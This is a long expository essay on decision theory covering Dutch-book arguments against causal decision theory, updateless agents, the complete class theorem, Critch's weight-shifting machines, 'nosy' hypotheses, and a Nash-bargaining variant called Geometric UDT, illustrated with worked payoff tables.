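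Demski replied that a decision theory should give good advice even to agents that don't always follow it, and that causal decision theory recommends selling the bet back for the rare act as well. The conclusion then becomes that the theory's advice would produce a certain loss if the agent followed it on every path, although the agent itself may not lose.

A causal agent might also avoid the argument by working out what it will do. In Newcomb's problem, which is set up like the earlier case of the closed box and the $10 note, a causal agent takes the note as well, since taking it can't change what is in the box. If the agent knows it will do this, its two expectations agree for that act and can differ only for the other one.

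That defence does not work with the two boxes. If a causal agent becomes sure that it will open the left box, it expects to find the money in the right one and changes its mind. The same happens if it becomes sure that it will open the right box. A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* suggested that such an agent might reconsider forever and never reach a decision, which would protect it from the bookmaker but leave it with neither box.

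Even where the argument works, it shows only that the two expectations should agree. Demski doesn't think agents should calculate counterfactuals by conditioning, because in the earlier case of the troll and the bridge, an agent that does so can prove that crossing ends badly, and so doesn't cross. His *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests that the agent could give crossing a counterfactual expectation of 10, and keep it at 10 even when supposing that such a proof exists. The agent would then cross anyway, so the proof would fail, and its conditional expectation could also be 10. The two expectations would therefore agree, although they would differ under the supposition that the proof exists. Demski has not constructed a theory that does this in general.

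### Paying to avoid a later choice

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a simpler scheme, the Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer can buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right with probability 0.75, so the box the buyer chooses has a 0.25 chance of containing money, and buying it has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

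A causal buyer reasons from his credences about what is already in the boxes. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. He expects to gain at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, so he buys it.

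To turn this into a certain loss, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to sell the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot yet commit to refusing the boxes, and he regards Tuesday's purchase as an event to predict. He expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays $0.20 to avoid it. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

Demski's bookmaker has to sell a bet on the agent's act and buy it back, but Oesterheld and Conitzer need only a purchase that the buyer already expects to regret. Their seller can make a profit at any accuracy above ½. If her accuracy is ½ + ε, she can do so by putting any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the box she expects the buyer to leave. At an accuracy of 0.75, that is between $2 and $4.

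A buyer who could toss a coin that the seller cannot predict would defeat the original scheme. But causal decision theory never makes him strictly prefer tossing the coin, and the seller can empty both boxes if she sees him toss it. Some causal theorists require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent is sure of making it. Without a coin, no option here is ratifiable. A buyer who is sure of choosing box 1 would prefer box 2, and one who is sure of buying nothing would expect money in both boxes and want to buy one. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a buyer who uses several probability distributions and judges each option by the worst one for it. He buys neither box, and still takes the extra money in Newcomb's problem.

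The main causal defence concerns the conflict between Monday and Tuesday. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would pay to commit itself before the prediction but would break an unenforced promise afterwards, because it could no longer affect the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, defends such conflicts more generally. An agent controls only its present act, so it should treat its later acts like those of another person. Two players who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. On this view, the Monday buyer makes the best of what he expects the Tuesday buyer to do.

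This explains why the Monday buyer pays, but not why the Tuesday buyer should choose a box that both of them expect to be a bad purchase. Some versions of causal decision theory do better in similar cases. In one of Ahmed's cases, pressing a button costs $1 if a reliable predictor expected it and earns $1 if not. The agent can then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. Pressing the button and taking the bet loses $0.50 either way. Schwarz argues in *A dutch book against CDT? (EDC, ch.8)* that the agent can avoid this loss by looking for choices that still seem best once it has settled on them, and taking the best of those. It then leaves the button alone, takes the bet and expects to win $0.50. In the Adversarial Offer, no choice still seems best once the buyer has settled on it, unless the buyer can randomise.

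### Betting on the Past

In Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy makes Suzie choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. Suzie believes that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does, but that she is still free to choose. The case has no predictor and no second stage.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
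| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

If Suzie takes Bet 2, the past caused her to take it, so P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. But a causal agent regards the past as fixed, so she uses the same credence p in P to evaluate both bets. Bet 1 is then worth 11p − 1 and Bet 2 is worth 11p − 10, so she values Bet 1 $9 more whatever p is. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory recommends a bet that is certain to lose over one that is certain to win.

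Billy's scheme depends on Suzie being unable to refuse both bets. If she could refuse both, and knew that as a causal agent she would never take Bet 2, she would be certain that P is false. Bet 1 would then be worth −$1 to her, and she would refuse it too. A bookmaker therefore can't use the case to extract money from a causal agent who understands herself, although it still tests which bet she should prefer.

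A causal theorist can also deny that P is outside Suzie's control. Schwarz points out in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that if she took Bet 1, the past would not have caused her to take Bet 2. Taking Bet 1 would therefore make P false, and causal decision theory would agree with Ahmed that she should take Bet 2. Ahmed avoids this objection by defining P more precisely, as the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, and the laws of the actual world together determine that Suzie lowers her hand, her signal for Bet 2. If P is true, it remains true even in an imagined world where a small break in those laws makes her raise her hand.

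Schwarz thinks this wording is ambiguous. A bet that everything is just as it actually is, for example, sounds impossible to lose, but had the bettor acted differently, something would not have been as it actually is. He also asks how Billy would settle the bets. If Billy just looks at Suzie's hand, the payoffs depend on her hand and not on the distant past, so a causal agent should take Bet 2.

Once P is clearly about the distant past, Schwarz's intuition is the opposite of Ahmed's. The case then looks to him like Newcomb's problem, with the past in place of the predictor, and a causal theorist can accept the advice to take Bet 1. He is also tempted to say that there is no fact about what Suzie should do. Cian Dorr replies instead that in a deterministic world, the past would have been different if she had acted differently. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*,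 explains that under determinism, the standard theory of counterfactuals implies that a different choice would require either a different past or a violation of the laws. Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, worries that disputes over such cases will become an unproductive clash of intuitions.

### An updateless agent's answers

All of these arguments are aimed at agents that evaluate acts by counterfactuals. An updateless agent can use either kind of expectation, so there are two questions to separate: whether it chooses whole policies, and how it calculates what each is worth. For the Adversarial Offer with the option to cancel, the values are as follows, if a causal agent thinks each box equally likely to contain the money:

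| Policy | Conditioning on the policy | Holding the boxes' contents fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $0.20 to cancel | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Refuse to cancel, buy a box | −$0.25 | +$0.50 |
| Refuse both offers | $0 | $0 |

Neither kind of agent pays to cancel, because refusing both offers always leaves the agent $0.20 better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer make this point about "policy-CDT", which follows the plan that a causal agent would have committed to. But policy-CDT still buys a box and loses $0.25 on average. An agent that conditions on its own choice avoids this expected loss too.

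Policy-CDT's recommendation also depends on when the agent would have made the commitment. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans it on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent's plan dates from its first decision, it leaves the extra money on Saturday, because a commitment made on Thursday could still have affected the scan. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision would come after the scan, so it would take the money.

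The other bets give the same pattern:

| Agent | Demski's revised bet on the left box | Adversarial Offer | Betting on the Past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, one act at a time | Buys it and sells it back, loses $0.50 | Buys a box | Bet 1 |
| Causal, whole policies | Refuses it | Buys a box | Bet 1 |
| Evidential, one act at a time | Buys it and keeps it, gains $2 | Buys nothing | Bet 2 |
| Updateless, conditioning on its policy | Buys it and keeps it, gains $2 | Buys nothing | Bet 2 |

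The two agents that condition profit from Demski's bet. They pay $1 for it and then deliberately open the left box, which is empty, so the bet pays $3. Anyone selling them bets on their own choices has to allow for this, as the seller of the beach ticket had to.

The last two rows are identical because none of these cases involves an observation that an updateful agent would treat differently. The bets therefore give a reason to use conditional expectations, but no reason to prefer an updateless agent to an evidential one that updates. Demski's revised argument includes a proof that the evidential agent's preferences stay consistent over time if payoffs depend only on the acts it actually takes, that is, when K is 0 in the price formula. Counterfactual mugging does not meet this condition, and Demski says in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that none of the proposals there deals with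 that problem.

The two agents fare differently on Conitzer's bets in white and black rooms, because the bets exploit an evidential agent that updates on the colour of its room. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, also describes a case with several choices in which evidential agents predictably do worse than causal ones, and notes that for almost any two theories, there are cases that favour each one.

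Demski's argument also applies to an updateless agent that intervenes on its policy. Suppose the agent faces the Omega that predicts from school reports and is right with probability 0.75, and thinks it is equally likely to adopt the policy of paying $10 or the policy of refusing. Conditional on the policy of paying, it expects ½ × 75 − ½ × 10 = $32.50. If it intervenes, the prediction stays at even odds and paying is worth ½ × 50 − ½ × 10 = $20. Before the agent chooses its policy, a bookmaker can sell it a bet that pays U − 20 if it adopts the policy of paying. At that point, the bet is worth ½ × 12.50 = $6.25 to the agent. If the bookmaker sells the bet for $2 and buys it back for $1 as the agent settles on a policy, the agent loses $1.

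The agent can avoid this loss in two ways. It can choose a policy that also covers the bookmaker's first offer, see that buying the bet and selling it back costs $1, and refuse the offer. Or it can work out that intervening always makes refusing Omega look $5 better than paying, and become certain that it will refuse. The bet on paying is then worth nothing to it. Either way, the agent can keep refusing the Omega with the school reports, and the bookmaker has no bet that makes it lose money for doing so.

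## Whether incompatible hypotheses cooperate

An updateless agent adds up gains and losses across worlds that cannot all be actual. When it pays Omega after heads, it loses $10 in one world to gain $100 in the other, and it gets nothing back in the world where it pays. If the two worlds were two people, we would naturally ask whether the one who loses had agreed to this.

We can ask the same question about hypotheses by treating each one as a subagent that has a share in the agent's decision and favours whichever policy is best in the world it describes. Hypotheses don't literally favour anything, but choosing under uncertainty is mathematically almost the same as compromising within a group, so we can check whether a policy benefits every subagent or only one of them.

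### Why the best policies maximise a weighted sum

The complete class theorem links the two subjects. Demski illustrates it with four options in two possible worlds. Three of the options came up earlier, and the fourth is worse than all the others, so we can suppose it is worth ½ in each world.

| Option | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 1 |
| D | ½ | ½ |

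Nobody should choose D, because A, B and C are all better in both worlds. As before, tossing a fair coin between B and C beats A in both worlds. More generally, if the agent picks B with probability λ and C otherwise, the mixture is worth 10 − 9λ in world 1 and 1 + 9λ in world 2. Both exceed A's payoff of 2 if λ is between 1/9 and 8/9.

That leaves B, C and mixtures of the two. These are Pareto-optimal, meaning no available alternative is better in one world without being worse in another. By the complete class theorem, every Pareto-optimal option maximises some weighted sum of values across worlds.

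The proof is geometric. Plot each option as a point, with its value in world 1 on the horizontal axis and its value in world 2 on the vertical axis. Tossing a suitable coin between two options can produce any point on the line between them, so the available points form a convex shape, one with no dents or holes. Now take a Pareto-optimal point and consider the region above it and to its right, where every point would be an improvement. This region is also convex, and it contains no available points. A straight line can always separate two convex shapes that do not overlap. If that line is

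wx + (1 − w)y = c

then every available point has a weighted sum of at most c, and the Pareto-optimal point has a weighted sum of exactly c. So w and 1 − w are the weights. Neither can be negative, because the region of improvements extends without limit upwards and to the right.

For mixtures of B and C, the line is x + y = 11, which weights the two worlds equally. Many lines fit at B alone, with any weight from 0 to ½ on world 1. No line fits at A, because B or C is always worth more. With a weight of w on world 1, B is worth 10 − 9w and C is worth 1 + 9w, and the larger of these is always at least 5.5.

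A weight can be 0, as Jessica Taylor pointed out in a comment on *Complete Class*. Suppose an agent announces a probability p that a coin will land heads, and loses (1 − p)² if it does and p² if it doesn't. Announcing 0 is Pareto-optimal, because any other answer does worse if the coin lands tails. But an agent that gave heads any positive weight w would announce w, so announcing 0 is optimal only under a prior that gives heads a weight of 0. Demski corrected his post, though he could not see how to construct such a case with finitely many options. If we think of the hypotheses as parties, a policy can therefore be Pareto-optimal while giving one party no weight.

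### From worlds to people

The same proof works with people in place of worlds. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a similar theorem about groups. Suppose every member of a group maximises expected utility, as does an observer who ranks options on the group's behalf, and the observer prefers one option to another whenever all the members do. Then the observer's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Harsanyi claimed the theorem was a new foundation for utilitarianism, but Amartya Sen later criticised it as hardly relevant to social ethics. A general worry is that utilities inferred from choices between gambles need not measure how well off anyone is, and similarly that the weights on worlds need not measure what the agent believes.

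Demski considers Harsanyi's theorem the best argument for utilitarianism, though he accepts that it doesn't require equal weights. He calls the parallel with choice under uncertainty "an amusing mathematical pun" and warns that the two kinds of weighted sum may still be different.

One difference is that the members of a group all exist, whereas at most one of several incompatible hypotheses is true. A group can therefore compensate someone who loses by one decision when it makes the next. Another difference is that each person's utility has its own scale. If we double the numbers that represent someone's utility and halve that person's weight, every decision stays the same, so the weights mean little until we have a way to compare one person's utility with another's. This difficulty does not arise for bets between agents that care only about money, because a dollar is the same in every world,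 but it does arise when the hypotheses disagree about what is valuable.

### Staking influence on predictions

The members of Harsanyi's group share one set of beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked what happens when they do not. Two parties build a machine that will act for both of them. Each has its own utility function and its own probabilities. They know each other's probabilities and have no wish to revise their own any further. By the same geometric argument as before, a Pareto-optimal policy for the machine maximises

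w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

where E₁ is an expectation under the first party's probabilities and E₂ an expectation under the second's. Critch's main result is about what the machine should do after it makes an observation o. It should take the act that maximises

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o]

So the machine multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine has seen. If it then rescales the weights to add up to 1, it has applied Bayes' rule.

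Suppose the two parties start with equal weights and forecast rain with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The weights then change as follows:

| | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Weight before | ½ | ½ |
| Weight after rain | 0.45/0.55 = 9/11 | 0.10/0.55 = 2/11 |
| Weight after no rain | 0.05/0.45 = 1/9 | 0.40/0.45 = 8/9 |

Each party can accept this in advance because each expects to gain influence. Based on its own forecast, the first party expects a final weight of 0.9 × 9/11 + 0.1 × 1/9, or about 0.75, and the second party expects the same for itself.

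*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows why a machine with fixed weights does worse. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. Splitting the cake gives each 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

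A robot with fixed weights cannot follow this policy. Whatever the cake's colour, it gives the whole cake to Bob if Alice's weight is below 1/3, gives it to Alice if her weight is above 2/3, and splits it if her weight is between those values. A robot that starts with equal weights and shifts them puts a weight of 0.9 on Alice after seeing a red cake. Giving her the whole cake then scores 27, while splitting it scores 20.

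The parties do not have to gamble just because the weights shift. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, the bet would be worth 18 to each. After seeing red, the robot would give Alice a weight of 0.6, which is below 2/3, so it would split the cake.

Critch describes such a machine as settling bets between the parties. The same description fits a single agent with several hypotheses. When the agent conditionalizes on an observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the observation. Updating therefore settles bets agreed in advance, in which each hypothesis stakes its weight on its predictions.

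Critch's proof relies on this similarity. He imagines a hidden coin that determines both how the world works and which party's utility function is correct. The Pareto-optimal machine acts like an ordinary Bayesian who doesn't know how the coin landed. Critch admits that the coin is a fiction, since it ties facts about the world to facts about what one ought to do. But he suggests that an agent built this way might feel as though it were answering a moral question by observing the world.

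A reader of *Complete Class* asked whether, in a group of people using such a system, someone with unusual preferences and wild beliefs would eventually lose all influence. Demski agreed that they would, and thought this might be too harsh, because a person who gets nothing from a group has no reason to cooperate with it. Each person also has only one weight, so someone who is bad at forecasting the weather loses influence over every other decision too.

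These worries are weaker inside one agent, where a refuted hypothesis cannot leave or retaliate. Critch also lists conditions that are unrealistic for people, who may have private information or exaggerate their beliefs to get a better deal. A single agent satisfies these conditions easily because it holds all the hypotheses and applies each one to the same observations.

Critch's updating rule also assumes that the best act after one observation does not depend on what the machine would have done after another, which means that K is 0 in the price formula. This assumption can fail even when there is only one agent. Critch says his setting is inappropriate for a machine that others might copy or simulate, since it could face problems like Newcomb's. In such cases the agent can still choose a whole policy by a weighted sum, but it may no longer be able to carry out that policy by shifting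 the weights after each observation.

### Hypotheses that care only about their own worlds

In the simplest case, no trade between the hypotheses is possible. In an example from Demski's *Geometric UDT*, people are about to switch on a superintelligent machine meant to do what they value. They think it equally likely that they value puppies or rainbows, and the machine will have enough evidence to determine which within three seconds. If they value rainbows, a universe filled with rainbows is worth 100 and one filled with puppies is worth 0. If they value puppies, a universe filled with puppies is worth 90 and one filled with rainbows is worth 0.

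| Policy | Value on the rainbow hypothesis | Value on the puppy hypothesis | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Make whichever people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make whichever people do not value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy is to make whatever people turn out to value. An updateless machine that follows this policy acts just as an updateful one would.

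The policy achieves the best possible result under each hypothesis, so no compromise is necessary. The weights therefore make no difference if both are above 0. The same would be true for two worlds with any other values, if the agent's acts in one did not matter in the other.

The machine also has to tell the worlds apart. Suppose it has only a sensor that correctly reports what people value with probability a. Following the sensor is worth 95a, while always making rainbows is worth 50, so the machine should follow the sensor only if a is above 10/19, or about 0.53. With a worse sensor, it makes rainbows every time and gets nothing if people value puppies. When the machine has to choose the same act under both hypotheses, the best act can be one that benefits only the hypothesis with more at stake.

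### Nosy hypotheses

A hypothesis is nosy if it implies that value also depends on what the agent does in worlds where the hypothesis is false. The name comes from "nosy neighbors", a phrase Demski credits to the LessWrong user Diffractor.

Value in one world can depend on what happens in another, because a world can contain facts about other worlds. If someone in the puppy world runs a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, what the machine does in the rainbow world is also a fact about the puppy world. Demski thinks mathematics alone may supply such facts, because somewhere it contains a good approximation of both worlds. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes by fixed rules. Someone who cares about puppy-like patterns in the Game of Life, even when no computer is running it, has nosy values.

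Suppose both hypotheses are as nosy as possible, so that rainbows or puppies count just as much in the other world as in their own. The values are then as follows:

| Policy | Value on the rainbow hypothesis | Value on the puppy hypothesis | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 + 90 = 180 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 100 + 100 = 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Make whichever people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
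| Make whichever people do not value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The best policy is now to make rainbows everywhere. If people value puppies, the machine will find this out within three seconds and make rainbows anyway.

Suppose that, on each hypothesis, what happens in the other world matters a fraction n as much as what happens in its own. In the puppy world, making puppies is then worth 90 on the puppy hypothesis, and making rainbows is worth 100n on the rainbow hypothesis. If the hypotheses have equal weight, the machine makes rainbows in the puppy world when n is above 0.9. When n is 1, the two worlds matter equally on both hypotheses, so the machine makes whichever has the greater weighted value in both worlds. If the rainbow hypothesis has weight w, the machine makes rainbows everywhere when w is above 9/19 and puppies everywhere when it is below.

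The result also depends on how the two scales compare. If puppies were worth 110 instead of 90, the machine in the nosy case would fill both worlds with puppies, but its policy in the first table would not change. An agent with nosy hypotheses therefore needs to compare value across hypotheses, which is much like comparing the utilities of different people. It is not clear what evidence could show that 90 on one scale is less than 100 on the other.

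In 2018, Demski described a possible limit on nosiness, in which each hypothesis has a fixed amount of concern to distribute, so assigning more to other worlds leaves less for its own. Suppose the rainbow hypothesis divides its 100 equally between the two worlds, while the puppy hypothesis puts all 90 on the puppy world. Puppies then win in the puppy world by 90 to 50, and rainbows win in the rainbow world by 50 to 0. Demski thought this tradeoff was plausible but did not prove it.

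One could also reject nosy hypotheses, as Vladimir Slepnev did in the same discussion. In his example, someone learns from Zeus that cows have feelings and concludes that eating cows would have been wrong even if Zeus had said that they feel nothing. Slepnev called such a preference irrational. He thought the sensible version was uncertainty about whether Zeus was telling the truth, which an agent can handle with ordinary evidence. Diffractor disagreed, arguing that one can reasonably hope for some accident to change the minds of the inhabitants of a mathematical universe who have decided that torture is good. In *Geometric UDT*, Demski is reluctant to give nosy hypotheses a probability of 0 because human values may well be nosy.

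One commenter on that post thought the all-rainbow policy was correct. The commenter argued that if neither hypothesis makes value depend on which universe the machine is in, the machine has no reason to find out and should make rainbows because they are easier to make. Demski agreed that this would be right if an even mixture of rainbows and puppies was the best description of what people want. But he meant the even odds as uncertainty about a single true answer. If that answer is puppies, filling the universe with rainbows is an avoidable catastrophe, because the machine knows the answer when it acts.

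The commenter replied that this distinction makes no difference if people's values are nosy. Someone who values rainbows would then want rainbows in the puppy world too, whatever its inhabitants think. Demski seemed to accept, in an unfinished draft included with his answer, that the case for matching people's values depends on those values not being fully nosy. Another commenter suggested instructing the machine to match the values it observes in the people around it, without trying to satisfy those values anywhere else. This would restore the first table, but it would do so by deciding in advance that values are not nosy.

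### Agreement and outvoting in Omega's game

A hypothesis can be nosy without placing any value on other worlds. Demski gives the example of an Omega in the puppy world that simulates the rainbow world and creates or destroys puppies depending on what the machine does there. The machine's actions in the rainbow world then matter to someone who cares only about nearby puppies.

Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi works the same way. If the digit is odd, the agent's wealth depends on what it would do after calculating that the digit is even. Omega's behavior therefore makes the "odd" hypothesis nosy. In general, K in the price formula can be nonzero only if some hypothesis is nosy.

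Paying is worth −$10 under the "even" hypothesis and $100 under the "odd" one, while refusing is worth nothing under either. Neither policy is better under both hypotheses, so both are Pareto-optimal and the complete class theorem does not determine which to choose. The agent pays when "odd" has a weight above 1/11, because the weighted sum then favours paying. Paying loses $10 under "even" and gains nothing there in return, so the choice results from the weights rather than from any agreement between the hypotheses.

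A defender of paying could appeal to the agent's agreement, before it knew the digit, to a policy with a higher total. But that agreement differs from one made by someone who doesn't know which side of a bet they will be on. That person can accept the risk of losing because they may turn out to be the winner. The "even" hypothesis can't turn out to be the "odd" one, so if it were a party with its own interests, it would have no reason to accept the policy.

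Real cooperation is possible in the symmetric variant of the mugging. In this variant, Omega asks for $10 whether the parity is even or odd, and rewards an agent that would also have paid if the parity had been different.

| Policy | If the digit is even | If the digit is odd | Expected value with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$90 | +$90 | $90 |
| Pay only if the digit is even | −$10 | +$100 | $45 |
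| Pay only if the digit is odd | +$100 | −$10 | $45 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Always paying leaves the agent richer than never paying, whichever hypothesis is true. But an agent that updates on the parity before deciding never pays. This has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the two hypotheses as the players.

But the agent chooses this deal only because its weights are fairly even. With a weight of w on "odd", paying only if the digit is even is worth 100w − 10(1 − w), which is more than $90 if w is above 10/11. An agent with a weight of 0.95 on "odd" expects $94.50 from that policy, so it drops the mutual deal and takes one in which the "even" hypothesis pays and gets nothing back. Maximising a weighted sum never gives the agent a policy that is worse than another on every hypothesis, but it doesn't protect any single hypothesis from losing. Critch makes the same point about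 groups: a machine that serves only one of its owners can still be Pareto-optimal, so he thinks Pareto optimality cannot be the only condition in a negotiation.

### Choices that weights describe but do not explain

Taylor's objection that the weighted sum may only rationalise a choice after the fact matters more when the hypotheses are treated as parties. If the parties reached a policy by bargaining, for example, some set of weights would fit the result even if nobody had used them.

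One way to test whether the weights are beliefs is to change the options and see whether the weights stay the same. Suppose an agent always chooses a mixture that is equally good in both worlds. With options B and C, it tosses a fair coin and gets 5.5 in each world, which fits equal weights. If C improves from (10, 1) to (20, 1), the agent chooses C with probability 9/28 and gets about 7.1 in each world. The only weights that fit this choice are 9/28 on world 1 and 19/28 on world 2. The agent has learned nothing about which world is actual, so if the weights were its beliefs, they should not have changed.

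Even the right weights may not determine a single policy. For example, equal weights leave the original B and C tied. Critch's machine has the same problem, and he suggests changing the parties' utilities very slightly so that the edge of the available region is curved. Slepnev suggested that parties merging into one agent could first choose its weights at random. They could toss a coin to choose between a weight on world 1 just above ½, which selects C, and one just below ½, which selects B. A fair coin produces the fair mixture, but the parties need some other reason to choose a fair coin.

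The proof also assumes that randomizing is harmless. Critch makes this assumption explicit by requiring that the machine's random numbers affect the world only through its actions. If a predictor instead ruins any agent that randomizes its choice, no available option beats A in both worlds. A is then Pareto-optimal, but still no weights give it the highest weighted sum.

A more basic assumption is that the agent's policy doesn't affect which world is actual. In the earlier case, a $10 note lies beside a closed box, and a predictor has put $100 in the box if it expects the agent to leave the note. If we list the worlds by what is in the box, taking the note is better by $10 whether the box is full or empty. Leaving it is therefore not Pareto-optimal, and no choice of weights makes it the best policy. But the box is full for an agent that would leave the note and empty for one that would take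 it.

An updateless agent avoids this mistake by listing worlds according to how the predictor works, since its policy doesn't change that. If the predictor is always right, leaving the note is worth $100 and taking it is worth $10. Such a list is harder to find when the agent is uncertain about mathematics, because the unknown facts include the outputs of its own program. Cases like this are behind Garrabrant's claim that arguments for probability fail for facts an agent controls. Demski left open whether the complete class theorem makes sense when sentences can refer to the agent. Slepnev suspected that the problem lay in logic itself, since a mathematical theory that proves a sentence has in effect already been updated on it.

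### An argument from choosing a successor

An April 2026 LessWrong post, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, objects that the complete class theorem assumes the agent already has a utility function, which is close to assuming that it is an optimiser. Demski had partly answered this objection in 2018 by suggesting that one start with only a ranking of options, including gambles, in each world and derive utilities from it with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The 2026 post also questions that theorem's assumptions and replaces them with two conditions on behaviour.

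A lottery is a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. The post's first condition, consequentialism, is that an agent's choice depends only on the ordered list of lotteries available to it. The second, reflective stability, concerns a leader who appoints a successor to face one of several situations, chosen at random. If one of the candidates would bring about the same results as the leader in every situation, the successor the leader appoints must produce the same distribution of outcomes as that candidate would.

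A leader that always picks the lottery with an expected payoff closest to 12 meets the first condition but not the second. It takes 14 when offered 14 or 20, and also when offered 14 or 8. If the two situations are equally likely, a successor that acts like the leader has an expected payoff of 14, while one that takes 14 in the first situation and 8 in the second has an expected payoff of 11. The leader appoints the second successor because 11 is closer to 12, even though that successor would not act as the leader does.

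The post proves that an agent meets both conditions if and only if it maximises expected utility, with further utility functions to break ties. The main step is to suppose that an agent could have moved its chosen lottery in one direction in one situation and in the opposite direction in another. The post then constructs two appointments in which this agent, as leader, faces the same list of lotteries but would have to choose differently to be stable. This is impossible if its choice depends only on the list, so no such pair of opposite moves can exist. The utilities then come from a separating plane, as in the complete class theorem.

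The complete class theorem takes utilities as given and derives weights on worlds. The post derives utilities instead, but it takes the probabilities in each lottery as given, so an agent can't use the new theorem to work out how much weight to give each of its hypotheses.

The theorem also does not apply directly to an agent that pays Omega. After the coin lands heads, the agent can either lose $10 for certain or lose nothing. A passer-by who asks for $10 and offers nothing in return gives it the same two lotteries. An updateless agent pays Omega and refuses the passer-by, so its choice does not depend only on the lotteries it faces. The theorem also assumes that the leader's choice of successor doesn't affect which situation arises. An AI that writes a successor to play Omega's game is in a different position, because Omega's payment depends on what the successor would do.

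One could apply the theorem to such agents by defining each outcome as a list of what happens in every possible world, as Slepnev does. Paying Omega and paying the passer-by then lead to different lists, because only the list for paying Omega includes a gain after tails. But a utility function over whole lists need not be a sum of the values of individual worlds. It could assign higher utility to lists that are good on one hypothesis, or to lists that are tolerable on all of them, and an agent with either utility function could appoint successors like itself.

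## Bargaining between hypotheses instead of adding them up

An agent that adds up value across hypotheses can leave one of them with nothing. If both hypotheses about what people value are fully nosy, the machine in Demski's example makes only rainbows, even after it learns that people value puppies. His November 2025 post *Geometric UDT* replaces the sum with a bargain. The agent starts from what an updateful agent would do and changes that only in ways that make no hypothesis worse off.

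### Multiplying the gains

The mathematician John Nash published the bargaining rule in 1950. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains that each party first works out the best it could get alone, then what it could get with its partner. The disagreement point is what the parties get if they make no deal. Nash's rule selects the deal that maximises the product of their gains over that point. Demski says he chose this rule mostly out of habit, and that others might work.

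In Geometric UDT, the parties are the hypotheses into which the agent has divided its prior. Let Vᵢ(ρ) be the expected utility of policy ρ if hypothesis i is true, and let π₀ be the policy that an updateful agent would follow. The agent chooses

π = argmaxᵨ Πᵢ (Vᵢ(ρ) − Vᵢ(π₀))

from the policies that make none of the brackets negative. Here Πᵢ means that we multiply the brackets for all the hypotheses together.

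If the disagreement point is the updateful policy, a hypothesis has more control in worlds where the evidence favours it. Demski suggests two versions of that policy. The agent could maximise expected utility using its updated probabilities, or pick a hypothesis at random according to those probabilities and act as if it were true (Thompson sampling). Both versions lead to the same action if the evidence is conclusive, as it is for the machine.

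Suppose the machine fills a fraction x of the rainbow world and a fraction y of the puppy world with rainbows, and fills the rest with puppies. With fully nosy hypotheses, this is worth 100(x + y) on the rainbow hypothesis and 90(2 − x − y) on the puppy hypothesis. The updateful policy has x = 1 and y = 0, so the gains over it are 100(x + y − 1) and 90(1 − x − y). If one gain is positive, the other is negative, so no deal can benefit both hypotheses, and each keeps its own world.

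By the complete class theorem, this policy still maximises a weighted sum, but the weights are 9/19 on rainbows and 10/19 on puppies, not ½ each. Demski calls the agent's actual probabilities its "honest prior" and the weights that fit the bargain its "fair prior". The agent uses the honest prior to work out the disagreement point, then acts as if it held the fair one.

### When both hypotheses can gain

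A deal becomes possible if, in each world, the machine can make more of what the other world's hypothesis values. Suppose the rainbow world is so dry that the machine can make only 60 units of rainbows there, though it could make 100 units of puppies instead. In the puppy world, it can make either 60 units of puppies or 100 of rainbows. Each hypothesis values a unit of its own good at 1, whichever world the unit is made in.

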